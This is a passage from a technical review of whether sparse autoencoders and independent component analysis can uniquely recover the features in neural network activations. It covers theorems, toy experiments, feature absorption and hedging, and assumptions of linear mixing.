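1. Include k·C(J, k) activation vectors for each possible set of k active features, with values varied enough that any k of these vectors span the same k-dimensional subspace as the features' directions.
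2. The alternative description also has only C(J, k) possible sets of active entries. For each set of features in A, at least k of the vectors must therefore share a set of entries in B.
3. These k vectors span a k-dimensional subspace, so the k columns of A and the k columns of B span the same subspace.
4. Two sets of features that have all but one member in common give subspaces that intersect in k − 1 dimensions. Repeating this step leads to single lines, which are the feature directions.

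With J = 16 and k = 3, there are 560 possible sets of features. The theorem requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 activation vectors, or 1,680 for each set. If the feature values are drawn at random for a given A, four vectors per set are enough with probability one, for a total of 2,240. If the sets are random too, 44,800 vectors keep the probability of failure below 5%. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to SAEs and uses 50,000 samples in a test of this size.

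These data requirements are impossible to meet for large dictionaries. With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible sets of active features, too many for any collection of text to include. Hillar and Sommer prove only that this much data is sufficient, and they cite experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded with less. Their theorem also assumes exact reconstruction and does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the solution.

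The theorem is also limited to comparing dictionaries of the same size and with the same limit k. It therefore gives no basis for choosing between the six-entry and nine-entry dictionaries for coloured shapes, which can both fit the data exactly. The ICA theorem, by contrast, determines the number of features, provided they are independent.

### Where sparsity and independence disagree

The two routes to unique directions depend on different properties of the features. In *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations*, Bénichou and Saito study one-hot features, where exactly one of n features equals 1 on each input and the others equal 0. These features are strongly dependent, but sparsity identifies them easily because every observed vector is one of the feature directions.

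Searching for the least dependent coordinates does not single out the original features. For five one-hot features in five dimensions, Bénichou and Saito find a second set of perpendicular directions with the same mutual information, a standard measure of dependence. In these coordinates, every input has one value of 0.6 and four values of −0.4, so no value is ever zero. Each new coordinate takes one value on a fifth of inputs and another on the rest, just as each original feature does.

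The overcomplete theorem does not apply to one-hot features either. If three of them have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, h takes only three values, at the corners of a triangle. Independent sources along two or more different lines would produce at least four values, because each value of one source can occur with each value of another, so no ICA model fits these activations.

The reverse happens with dense features. Suppose "cat" and "car" are independent, uniform between −1 and 1, and stored in perpendicular directions. ICA identifies both. Counting non-zero entries can't distinguish them from their sum and difference, since all four are non-zero on almost every input. Minimising the usual sparsity penalty, the average of |s₁| + |s₂|, selects the wrong pair, because the penalty is 1 for "cat" and "car" but about 0.94 for their sum and difference divided by √2. Bénichou and Saito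 use the same uniform example to show that sparsity selects axes rotated by 45 degrees.

ICA still determines the directions of three independent uniform features in a plane, but not their values. All three features are active on almost every input, so unique values would require the spark condition at level 3. For a matrix with three columns, that condition requires all three columns to be linearly independent, which is impossible in two dimensions.

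### A uniqueness guarantee for sparse autoencoders

Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still give different codes for the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs inputs equally accurately but activates different entries on some of them. Their construction includes two perpendicular entries and two more in the same plane. For example, (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it is also √5/3 times the sum of (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, so both codes use two active entries. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary does not ensure stable codes, but it does not show that trained dictionaries behave this way. In the construction, all the entries lie in a subspace of only k dimensions.

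RIP would rule out such cases, but checking it for every combination of entries is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues therefore introduce an approximate version, which considers only combinations that occur in the data. For any two inputs, they take all the entries active on either one and require the RIP inequality for codes that use only those entries. Their theorem applies to two SAEs that both meet this condition with the same δ below 1, and makes further assumptions, chiefly:

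- **Richness:** for every entry, some two inputs have that entry as their only active entry in common. For any two entries, there are also two inputs with no active entries in common, one using the first entry and the other using the second.
- **Diversity:** for each set of k entries that occurs together, the values vary in all k dimensions.
- **Accuracy:** both SAEs reconstruct every input with an error of at most ε, where ε is sufficiently small.

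Under these assumptions, the two dictionaries and their codes must agree up to order and sign, except for differences that shrink in proportion to ε. The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's. Diverse inputs determine the subspace for each set of active entries, and two subspaces that share a single entry intersect in that entry's line. The data no longer have to contain every possible combination of entries, only enough to isolate each one. But richness fails if "dog" is never active without "animal", because any two inputs that share "dog" also share "animal".

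While formalizing the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker, Nelson and colleagues found that their original diversity assumption was too weak and replaced it. Lean now verifies the main argument and its explicit bounds, but the step that derives the required variety of codes from the new assumption still has only a conventional proof.

They also designed an "identifiable SAE" (iSAE), which uses the signed AbsTopK activation function and adds a training penalty on overlap between entries that compete to represent the same input. A second version, iSAE-ME, replaces the single-layer encoder with one that refines its code in five steps. Nelson and colleagues trained several copies of each model from different random starting values, using dictionaries of 4,096 entries with 40 active. The table compares results on synthetic data with random directions and on activations from the language model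 Pythia-160M. Similarity is the mean absolute cosine similarity between matched entries of two dictionaries. Overlap is the number of entries active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

| Data | SAE | Squared error | Similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
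| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the synthetic data, iSAE-ME recovers almost the same dictionary and codes every time. The synthetic features take both signs, so the non-negative TopK model is at a disadvantage. AbsTopK learns a fairly stable dictionary, and applying a slower sparse-coding algorithm to that dictionary raises the overlap of the codes from 0.487 to 0.914. Most of the remaining instability in its codes therefore comes from the single-layer encoder, which is consistent with the limits that O'Neill and colleagues proved.

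On Pythia-160M, no version improves both stability and reconstruction. The iSAE is more stable than TopK but reconstructs slightly less accurately, while iSAE-ME has the lowest error and the least stable codes. The gain in stability comes from allowing signed values, since adding the overlap penalty to AbsTopK lowers the overlap in active entries from 0.631 to 0.526. With 40 active entries per input, that is a drop from roughly 31 shared entries to 28, compared with 23 for TopK. On the image model DINOv2, the penalty raises the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585, but iSAE-ME again has the lowest error and the least stable codes. The versions differ negligibly on a test of how well a few entries can detect known concepts, with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909 on Pythia-160M.

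Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to training difficulties. But these SAEs are also far from the accuracy the theorem requires. With 40 active entries and δ at zero, its most favourable value, ε must be below about 0.7% of a constant that measures the diversity of the codes. For activation vectors of length one, that constant can't be much larger than 1. The best squared error on Pythia-160M, 0.148, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.38, more than 50 times the limit.

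## Are features independent?

The uniqueness theorem requires features to be independent over the chosen distribution of inputs, and the features of ordinary text almost certainly are not. A passage about poodles is also about dogs, and a token can't be both "cat" and "car". SAEs have still recovered moderately correlated features exactly in toy experiments. But when one feature implies another, neither independence nor sparsity identifies the features the experimenter put in.

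### What independence requires

On-off features are independent if, for every group of them, the probability that all are active together is the product of their individual probabilities. Pairwise independence is not enough. Suppose that features 1 and 2 are each on for half of the inputs, independently of each other, and feature 3 is on when exactly one of them is. Every pair is then independent, but any two of the features determine the third.

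Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence, and features can be both sparse and uncorrelated without being independent. Suppose two signed features are both zero on the same 99% of inputs. On the remaining 1%, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of the other's sign. These features are sparse and uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because whenever one is zero, so is the other. For two on-off features, zero correlation guarantees independence, so correlation is a reasonable first measurement for such pairs.

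### Dependence in text

Language makes features dependent in several ways, the strongest of which is implication. Say the "dog" feature is active on 1% of inputs and the "poodle" feature on 0.1%. If they were independent, both would be active on 0.001% of inputs. But since every poodle is a dog, both are active on 0.1%, a hundred times as often.

Mutual exclusion is harder to detect, and a researcher who measures only pairs of features could easily miss it. Suppose a layer has one feature for each of 1,000 equally common tokens, and exactly one is active at each position. The correlation between any two of these features is only about −0.001. Yet if the features were independent and had the same frequencies, exactly one would be active at only 37% of positions.

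Sharing a topic also makes features dependent. Suppose 10% of inputs are computer code, and two features are active only on code, each on 10% of the code inputs, independently of the other. Across all inputs, each feature is active on 1% and both are active together on 0.1%. That is ten times the rate expected under independence, though their correlation is only 0.09. In activations collected from code alone, the same two features would be independent. Shared syntax has similar effects. For example, a feature for nouns and a feature for words that follow "the" will often be active together.

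In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 SAE entries at layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. They then grouped entries that tended to be active in the same blocks. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

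We would expect shared topics to produce these groups. ICA concerns dependence between entries on the same token, and two entries active in the same block may not be active on the same token. But if both are more common in code blocks, they will also be correlated across tokens drawn from the whole collection, unless they tend to avoid the same tokens within blocks. A more serious limitation is that the measurement uses SAE entries, which training can make more or less dependent than the network's own features.

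### Mixed terms in the fourth cumulant

The proof of the uniqueness theorem uses independence to write the log characteristic function of h as a sum with one term per feature. Dependent features add terms that involve several features at once. The fourth cumulant shows the effect most concretely. For features with mean zero, the cross-cumulant of features i, j, k and l is

κᵢⱼₖₗ = E[sᵢsⱼsₖsₗ] − E[sᵢsⱼ]E[sₖsₗ] − E[sᵢsₖ]E[sⱼsₗ] − E[sᵢsₗ]E[sⱼsₖ]

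When all four indices are the same, this is the ordinary fourth cumulant κᵢ. If the features are independent, every other cross-cumulant is zero. For two features, with x = a₁·u and y = a₂·u, the fourth cumulant of the projection u·h is

κ₁x⁴ + 4κ₁₁₁₂x³y + 6κ₁₁₂₂x²y² + 4κ₁₂₂₂xy³ + κ₂y⁴

If the features are independent, only the first and last terms remain, and they reveal the two directions. When the middle terms are not zero, decomposing the cumulant tensor into fourth powers may not recover the feature directions, even if the decomposition is unique.

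Suppose, for example, that the two code features each have the value 1 when active and that their directions are perpendicular. The fourth cumulant of u·h then has its maxima about 7 degrees from each feature's direction, towards the other feature. A method that looks for these maxima would return directions 75 degrees apart instead of 90.

The two signed features that are always active together give a worse result. If their directions are perpendicular, the fourth cumulant is 0.0097 along each feature's direction and 0.0197 along the diagonals between them, so the method would return the sum and difference of the features. Removing correlations first, as FastICA does, would not help, because these features are already uncorrelated.

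The answer can be unique even when features are dependent. In the earlier "cat" and "car" example, an ICA model fits the selected texts exactly, and its only solution is the sum and difference. Usually, however, no set of independent sources fits dependent features exactly, so the theorem does not apply.

### A parent feature and its child

When one feature implies another, this causes a more basic problem than tilted directions. Suppose a parent feature, "dog", is active on 20% of inputs, and its child, "poodle", is active on half of those inputs and no others. Both have the value 1 when active, and their directions a₁ and a₂ are not collinear. A second pair of features fits the same activations: "dog but not poodle", with direction a₁, and "poodle", with direction a₁ + a₂.

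| Input | Probability | Activation vector | Values of "dog" and "poodle" | Values of "dog but not poodle" and "poodle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 0.8 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Another dog | 0.1 | a₁ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Poodle | 0.1 | a₁ + a₂ | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both pairs reconstruct every activation vector exactly. The intended pair has 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 active features per input on average, and the alternative has 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. An objective that rewards sparsity therefore selects the alternative.

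Neither pair of features is independent, so independence can't be used to choose between them. "Dog" and "poodle" are active together on 10% of inputs, compared with 2% if they were independent, and the alternative features are never active together, compared with 1%. No ICA model fits these activations, because h takes only three values, as it did for the three one-hot features.

Choosing the least dependent pair would not recover the intended features either, because the mutual information between "dog" and "poodle" is 0.27 bits, compared with 0.02 bits for the alternative pair.

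We could satisfy the theorem's premise that the underlying variables are independent by changing the model. Let B₁ be 1 if the input mentions a dog and 0 otherwise, and let B₂ be an independent coin toss that determines whether any such dog is a poodle. Then h = B₁a₁ + B₁B₂a₂. B₁ and B₂ are independent, but h depends on their product, so the model no longer satisfies the theorem's premise that the mixing is linear.

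The activations alone therefore don't show that "dog" and "poodle" are the right pair of features. One could also check how the network uses the activations, for example whether later layers respond to the "dog" direction when the dog is a poodle.

### Feature absorption

SAEs trained on language models do learn dictionaries like the alternative pair. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this feature absorption, because the child's entry absorbs the parent's direction and the parent's entry is inactive whenever the child is active.

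They prove that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without affecting reconstruction. Let p₁₁ be the probability that parent and child are both active, and p₁₀ the probability that the parent is active alone. Assume that a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and have length one. For any δ between 0 and 1, consider an SAE with these two entries:

- The parent's entry has direction a₁ and computes ReLU((a₁ − δa₂)·h).
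- The child's entry has direction a₂ + δa₁ and computes ReLU(a₂·h).

When both features are active, the codes are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is exact, since (1 − δ)a₁ + (a₂ + δa₁) = a₁ + a₂. The average penalty is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, which falls steadily from 2p₁₁ + p₁₀ to p₁₁ + p₁₀ as δ rises from 0 to 1, so training can move from the intended features to full absorption without ever increasing the loss. In the "dog" and "poodle" example, the penalty falls from 0.3 to 0.2. If all dictionary directions must have length one, the child's code has to grow to √2, and the penalty falls only to 0.24.

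Chanin and colleagues observed this in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four were independent, an SAE with four entries recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 could be active only together with feature 0, again on 5% of inputs, the SAE learned the absorbed version of that pair but still recovered the two independent features.

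Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied, its entry could still respond weakly while feature 1 was active. The entry was 0.22 when both true values were 1, but shut off when the true value of feature 0 fell to 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when 5% of feature 1's occurrences lacked feature 0, so absorption does not require feature 0 to be active every time feature 1 is.

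The study looked for absorption in trained models using the first letters of words. A word determines its first letter, so a feature for the word implies a feature for the letter. In one SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a main entry responds to most tokens that start with "S" but not to "short", which activates a separate entry for that word. The "short" entry's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main entry's is, but the "short" entry is about five times as active, so the two contribute similar amounts along the "starts with S" direction.

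Setting the "short" entry to zero strongly affected how well Gemma could name the first letter. This effect was no longer significant after the experimenters removed the entry's component along the "starts with S" direction. The activations alone could not provide this kind of evidence. The network uses the "starts with S" direction on "short" too, which supports describing letters and words with separate features, at least for this task.

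Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active entries. An entry labelled "deception" that is used for safety monitoring could therefore respond correctly on most examples but miss a specific kind of deception that has its own entry.

### The geometry of correlated features

Dependence can also change the directions in which a network stores its features. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on two kinds of dependent features. Correlated features were all zero or all non-zero together, with separately drawn values. Among anticorrelated features, at most one could be non-zero at a time.

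The toy models tended to store correlated features in perpendicular directions, where they do not interfere. This was impossible with three correlated pairs in only two dimensions, so the models arranged the six features in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. They placed anticorrelated features in opposite directions. Mutual exclusion therefore violates the independence premise and can also lead to collinear directions, which violate another premise of the theorem.

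When correlated features were less sparse, pairs began to collapse, meaning that the network stored only the sum (a + b)/√2 rather than features a and b separately. No pairs collapsed when each was active on at most 5% of inputs, and all three collapsed when each was active on roughly 25% to 50%. After a collapse, the activations no longer contain the difference between the two features, so no method could recover both.

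One result is more favourable to ICA. In a toy model with two sets of ten correlated features, represented in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues suggest that when only one set is active, researchers might be able to treat the features as if there were no superposition. The values within an active set are also independent in this model, so Comon's theorem would apply to those inputs. In a language model, however, researchers would first have to find inputs that activate only one set.

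Real data may not produce the regular shapes found in toy models with independent features. Shi and colleagues note that correlations between features can lead to clusters and cycles instead.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

An SAE with too few entries can mix correlated features even when neither implies the other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated this in *Feature Hedging* with two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single entry.

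A short calculation shows why. Suppose the entry has the value 1 exactly when feature 1 is active. The squared error is then smallest when the SAE's constant vector is the average activation on inputs without feature 1, and the entry's direction is the difference between the averages with and without it:

a₁ + [P(2 active | 1 active) − P(2 active | 1 inactive)]a₂

The entry lies along a₁ only if the bracket is zero, meaning the two features are independent. The table compares this prediction with the trained SAEs.

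| Relation | P(2 active \| 1 active) | P(2 active \| 1 inactive) | Predicted share of a₂ | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Feature 2 implies feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About 0.25 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive, but none under a strong sparsity penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

The calculation also explains the constant vector in the independent case, which had a component of 0.2 along a₂. In the second row, letting the entry respond more strongly when both features are active raises the best share from 0.2 to about 0.24, close to the measured value.

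When the SAE had two entries, it recovered both features perfectly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, so an SAE can succeed even when features aren't independent. The experimenters knew there were two features, but nobody knows how many a language model has.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by adding 64 entries to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking whether the old entries lost components along the new directions. They subtracted the change along random directions and compared the result with an SAE trained for the same time without new entries. In one case study, where a new entry represented style sheets in web pages, the old entry that lost the largest component along the new direction represented the HTML attribute "rel", which pages use to link to style sheets.

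Hedging was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 entries or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536, the largest size tested. This is indirect evidence that features in these models are dependent, because in the toy experiment an entry for an independent feature would not have absorbed the missing feature. Interference between overlapping directions could also contribute, which the toy experiment cannot rule out because its features were perpendicular.

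Making the dictionary larger reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first entries of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own, reduce absorption but bring back hedging, because those first entries act as a narrow SAE. In a toy model with one parent feature and three equally common child features, the two errors nearly cancelled when the loss for the first entries was given a quarter of its full weight. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

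### The number of active entries

An SAE of the right size can still mix correlated features if it allows the wrong number of active entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. Feature 0 had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the others, which were uncorrelated with one another.

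An SAE with an average of two active entries recovered all five features. At an average of 1.8, the entries for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component of feature 0, even though training started from the correct dictionary. The component was negative with correlations of −0.4, and there was no mixing without correlations.

In a larger experiment with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five active entries had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Choosing the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct one. Allowing too many active entries also caused mixing, though many entries remained correct.

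An SAE can mix independent features when its limit on active entries is too strict. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that mixing lowers the error for an SAE with two entries, no offsets and only one entry active at a time. Their proof needs only that the two features sometimes occur together, so it covers independent features. For example, suppose two independent features are each active on 10% of inputs, always with the value 1. By the paper's formula, tilting one entry about six degrees towards the other feature reduces the expected error from 0.0100 to 0.0089.

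The right number of active entries is unknown for a language model. In toy models, the average similarity between dictionary directions was lowest at the correct number, so the researchers used low similarity as a guide. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity began to rise sharply when the average number of active entries fell below roughly 200, and SAEs near this point were also the best at detecting known concepts. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active entries. The researchers caution that some of the similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one.

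Li and colleagues also found that SAE entries that occur in the same documents have similar directions, far more than chance would explain. The network may store related features close together, like the side-by-side pairs in the toy models, or the similarity may arise because the SAE has too few active entries. Their SAE had an average of only 41, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that similarity between directions was lowest at around 200 to 300 for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. If 41 is too few, the SAE would mix positively correlated features, and their entries would look similar even if the network's own directions were perpendicular.

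### Weaker assumptions

One response to dependence is to require independence only between groups of features. Independent subspace analysis uses the model

h = A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + A₃s₃ + …

where each s is now a vector containing a group of features. Features in the same group may depend on each other, but the groups are independent. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) sketches a proof that the decomposition is unique if no group can be divided further into independent parts, and it places no restriction on the sizes of the groups.

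This approach recovers the subspace that each group spans but not the directions within it. In the "dog" and "poodle" example, it would identify the plane that contains a₁ and a₂. Both pairs of features span this plane, so identifying it doesn't determine which pair to choose. For other features, such as those that vary around a circle, the subspace may be all we want.

The proof also covers only separable models, in which a linear map can recover the sources, so it does not apply to superposition. The groups in a language model could also be very large. If shared topics and syntax link all the features, there is only one group, and the unique answer is the whole activation space. The clusters that Li and colleagues found would not be suitable groups, because a document that activates many entries for code probably activates fewer entries for English prose.

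A second response is to replace independence with sparsity. The theorems of Hillar and Sommer and of Nelson and colleagues do not assume independence, but both require combinations of active features that never occur if "poodle" always comes with "dog". Better proofs could not remove this limitation, because both dictionaries in the example fit the data and the unintended one is sparser.

Sparsity helps more when the dependence between features is weaker, as the toy experiments with correlated features show. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a guarantee for a particular SAE training algorithm as long as a measure of feature co-occurrence stays below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In its experiments on synthetic data, the learned directions clearly matched the true ones below this threshold but not at it. The threshold falls as n grows, reaching 0.001 for a million features.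 According to the paper, co-occurrence is often high when two concepts are strongly correlated or when the data mix several concepts, and both are common in text.

Finally, one could treat independence as an approximation. If all the cross-cumulants are small compared with the features' own cumulants, the estimated directions should be close to the true ones. The dictionary would no longer be exactly unique, since several slightly different ones may fit about equally well, but approximate directions could be enough for many purposes.

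However, the approximation can fail even when every pairwise correlation is small. For the two code features, a correlation of 0.09 shifted each estimated direction by about 7 degrees, by adding roughly a tenth of the other feature's direction. If a feature were correlated this strongly with 100 others in mutually perpendicular directions, the same rough calculation would add a component of length √100 × 0.1 = 1. This equals the length of the feature's own direction, so the approximation would no longer hold.

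## Is the mixing linear?

The uniqueness argument assumes linear mixing, meaning that h = As holds exactly, with the same matrix A for every input. This assumption is hard to test separately from independence, because a model can often satisfy one by violating the other. In the earlier example, "dog" and "poodle" mix linearly but are dependent. Replacing them with the independent variables B₁ and B₂ removes the dependence, but h then depends on the product of B₁ and B₂, so the mixing is no longer linear. ICA requires a single set of features that are both independent and linearly mixed.

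### Three claims about linearity

"Linear representation" can mean at least three things:

| Claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | A weighted sum of the entries of h gives s₁ | h = (s₁, s₁s₂) |
| Constant effect | Raising s₁ by one always adds the same vector a₁ | h = s₁a₁ + r, where r is any function of the other features |
| Linear mixing | Every feature has a constant effect, and h is the sum of these effects | h = s₁a₁ + … + s_Ja_J |

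In the first example, a linear probe can recover s₁ from the first coordinate alone. But raising s₁ by one adds the vector (1, s₂), so s₁ has no fixed direction.

A successful probe for deception is therefore evidence only of linear readout. Steering relies on a constant effect, as does the word-vector arithmetic with "king" and "queen". ICA needs linear mixing, which is a claim about the whole activation vector, including features that nobody has looked for. Linear mixing doesn't guarantee linear readout either, because overlapping features interfere.

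For on-off features, we can always restore linear mixing by adding more features. Any function of two on-off features has the form

c + s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₁s₂b

so an interaction between them is equivalent to a third feature, "both active", with direction b. This feature depends on the other two, so the repair breaks independence.

Representing such combinations can help a network distinguish scenes that contain the same features. Klindt and colleagues point out that adding vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same result for a blue triangle and a red square as for a blue square and a red triangle. A network needs more than these four fixed vectors to tell the two scenes apart.

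### Unrestricted nonlinear mixing

If h = f(s), where f can be any smooth invertible function, independence no longer determines the features. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed this in 1999 with a generalization of a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For two observed variables x₁ and x₂, Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the construction as follows. Define

z = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

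which is the probability, given the value of x₁, that the second variable is no larger than its observed value. Whatever x₁ is, z is uniform between 0 and 1. So z is independent of x₁, and together they determine x₂.

For example, suppose "cat" and "car" are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let t be their sum, and let z be the position of "car" within the range that t allows, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If t is at most 1, "car" is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and t, so z = car/t. If t is greater than 1, "car" is equally likely to be anywhere between t − 1 and 1, so z = (car − t + 1)/(2 − t). The sources t and z are independent, and "cat" and "car" can be calculated from them. "Cat plus car" is therefore as legitimate a feature as "cat", although linear ICA rules it out. The same construction works for almost any other smooth function of the two.

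If the mixing can be nonlinear, non-Gaussian sources don't avoid the rotation problem that Gaussian sources have. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe a method that stretches each source until it is Gaussian, rotates the result, and reverses the stretching. For two sources uniform between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation turns the values (0.9, 0.5) into about (0.82, 0.82). The new sources are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each mixes both originals.

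Gresele and colleagues also note that Darmois's construction produces independent components even if the original sources were dependent. Any smooth distribution of h in d dimensions therefore fits a nonlinear ICA model with d sources. Without a restriction on the mixing, we could not infer from the activations that a layer has more features than dimensions.

Extra information can restore uniqueness. Hyvärinen and colleagues review theorems for data divided into known segments, where the sources stay independent but their distributions change between segments. Subtracting the log density of h in one segment from its log density in another removes the term containing the derivatives of f. With enough segments, the remaining equations determine the sources up to a separate nonlinear transformation of each. Genres or languages could serve as segments of text, but the basic theorem requires as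 many dimensions as sources, so it does not cover superposition, where sources outnumber dimensions.

### Slightly nonlinear mixing

These counterexamples all use strongly nonlinear mixing, so they don't show that slight nonlinearity is harmful. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, studied mixtures of the form As + r(s), where A is invertible and r is a small nonlinear perturbation. They proved that the data still determine A and the sources approximately, with an error that depends on the size of r.

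Buchholz and Schölkopf also showed why it isn't enough to restrict the mixing to a limited class of functions. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, and by an existing theorem, piecewise linear mixing of Gaussian sources is identifiable up to a linear map. But piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function, including a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the origin. Such a rotation leaves a rotationally symmetric Gaussian distribution unchanged. They generated data with a piecewise linear approximation of this rotation and trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode and regenerate data. They started the network at the true mixing, but training moved it to a simple linear transformation.

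The guarantee for slightly nonlinear mixing covers neither overcomplete models nor dependent sources. Small interactions could also add up when many features are active. Suppose 40 features are active, each contributing a vector of length one, and every pair adds an interaction vector of length 0.01. The 780 interactions have a combined length of about 0.28 if they are all perpendicular, but 7.8 if they all point the same way. By comparison, the 40 features have a combined length of about 6.3 if they are perpendicular.

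### Why classifiers might learn linear representations

The main theoretical argument for linearity comes from *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024). In its model of the data, each class c, such as "dog", has a unit vector v_c. The latent variables z, which play the role of features, form a point on a sphere. Within a class, the density of z is proportional to exp(κv_c·z), so the points cluster around v_c. An unknown function g then turns z into an image without losing information.

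A network computes h from the image, and a linear classifier predicts the class from h. Reizinger and colleagues prove that h is a linear function of z if the network and the classifier together reach the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. For equally common classes, the reason is as follows:

1. The true log odds between classes c and c′ are κ(v_c − v_c′)·z, which is linear in z.
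2. The predicted log odds are (w_c − w_c′)·h, where w_c is the classifier's weight vector for class c.
3. At the optimum, the two are equal for every pair of classes.
4. If the classes differ in enough directions, these equations have only one solution for h, and it is linear in z.

So the network undoes g, however complicated g is. But much of the linearity comes from the assumptions, which define the latent variables as quantities in which the log odds are linear. If the cube of a latent variable were the more natural feature, h would still be linear in the variable, not in its cube.

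A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts the next token with a linear readout from its last layer. The theorem applies only to that layer, but researchers often train SAEs on earlier ones.

Klindt and colleagues made this theorem the first step of a three-step account of interpretability: training makes representations linear in the latent variables, sparse coding separates those variables, and interpretability tests check the result. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) presents the same three steps.

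To test additivity, Klindt and colleagues generated images of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of both together. They added a vision model's activation vectors for the two single images and compared the sum with the model's vector for the combined image. Across ten such examples, the sum was significantly more similar to the combined image's vector than the two single-image vectors were to each other (p < 10⁻⁵). When they repeated the test on raw pixels, the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.88).

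This comparison doesn't establish exact linearity. Adding two vectors strengthens their shared components relative to the rest, so the sum could beat that baseline even if the combined image had nothing else in common with either. The pixel result suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, but ten examples are too few to show that the remaining error is small.

The theorem also has a serious gap for superposition, because it assumes that h has as many dimensions as there are latent variables. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this and note that superposition is interesting because real networks seem to have fewer dimensions than features.

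### When the layer is too narrow

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) address this gap. They assume n latent variables z and class probabilities softmax(W*z), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. They call the rank of W* after centring its columns the effective dimension n′, which is the number of independent combinations of latent variables that affect the class. The network has an m-dimensional layer h(z) and a linear readout U.

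If m is at least n′, every optimal network satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W*

where the readout ignores ν(z). The part of h that affects the prediction is therefore linear, but ν can be any continuous function. Linear mixing of the whole activation vector follows when m = n′, because the readout then has no dimensions to ignore.

If m is smaller than n′, the optimal encoder is generically nonlinear. A slightly simplified version of the proof goes as follows:

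1. Suppose that a linear encoder h = Az with readout U is optimal. For every possible input, h must then be the best activation vector given U, since otherwise a continuous encoder could do better by changing h near that input. This requires Uᵀ(q − p) = 0, where p contains the true class probabilities and q the predicted ones.
2. Because m is less than n′, we can move z in some direction that leaves Az unchanged but affects the class. Then q stays the same while p changes.
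3. So Uᵀp has to stay constant as p changes. Apart from a shared factor, the class probabilities change as exponentials, generically with different rates. No such combination of them can stay constant unless all rows of U are equal.
4. But if all rows of U are equal, the network predicts equal probabilities for all classes, and another linear encoder does better. This contradicts the assumption that the first one was optimal.

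Zhou and Klindt assume that z has a continuous, positive density on an open set. Sparse features that are exactly zero with positive probability don't have such a density on the whole space. However, the proof only requires that z can move a short distance without changing Az, which is possible if more than m features can be active at once. Independent toy features meet this condition because any number of them can be active together, so the conclusion should apply to them too.

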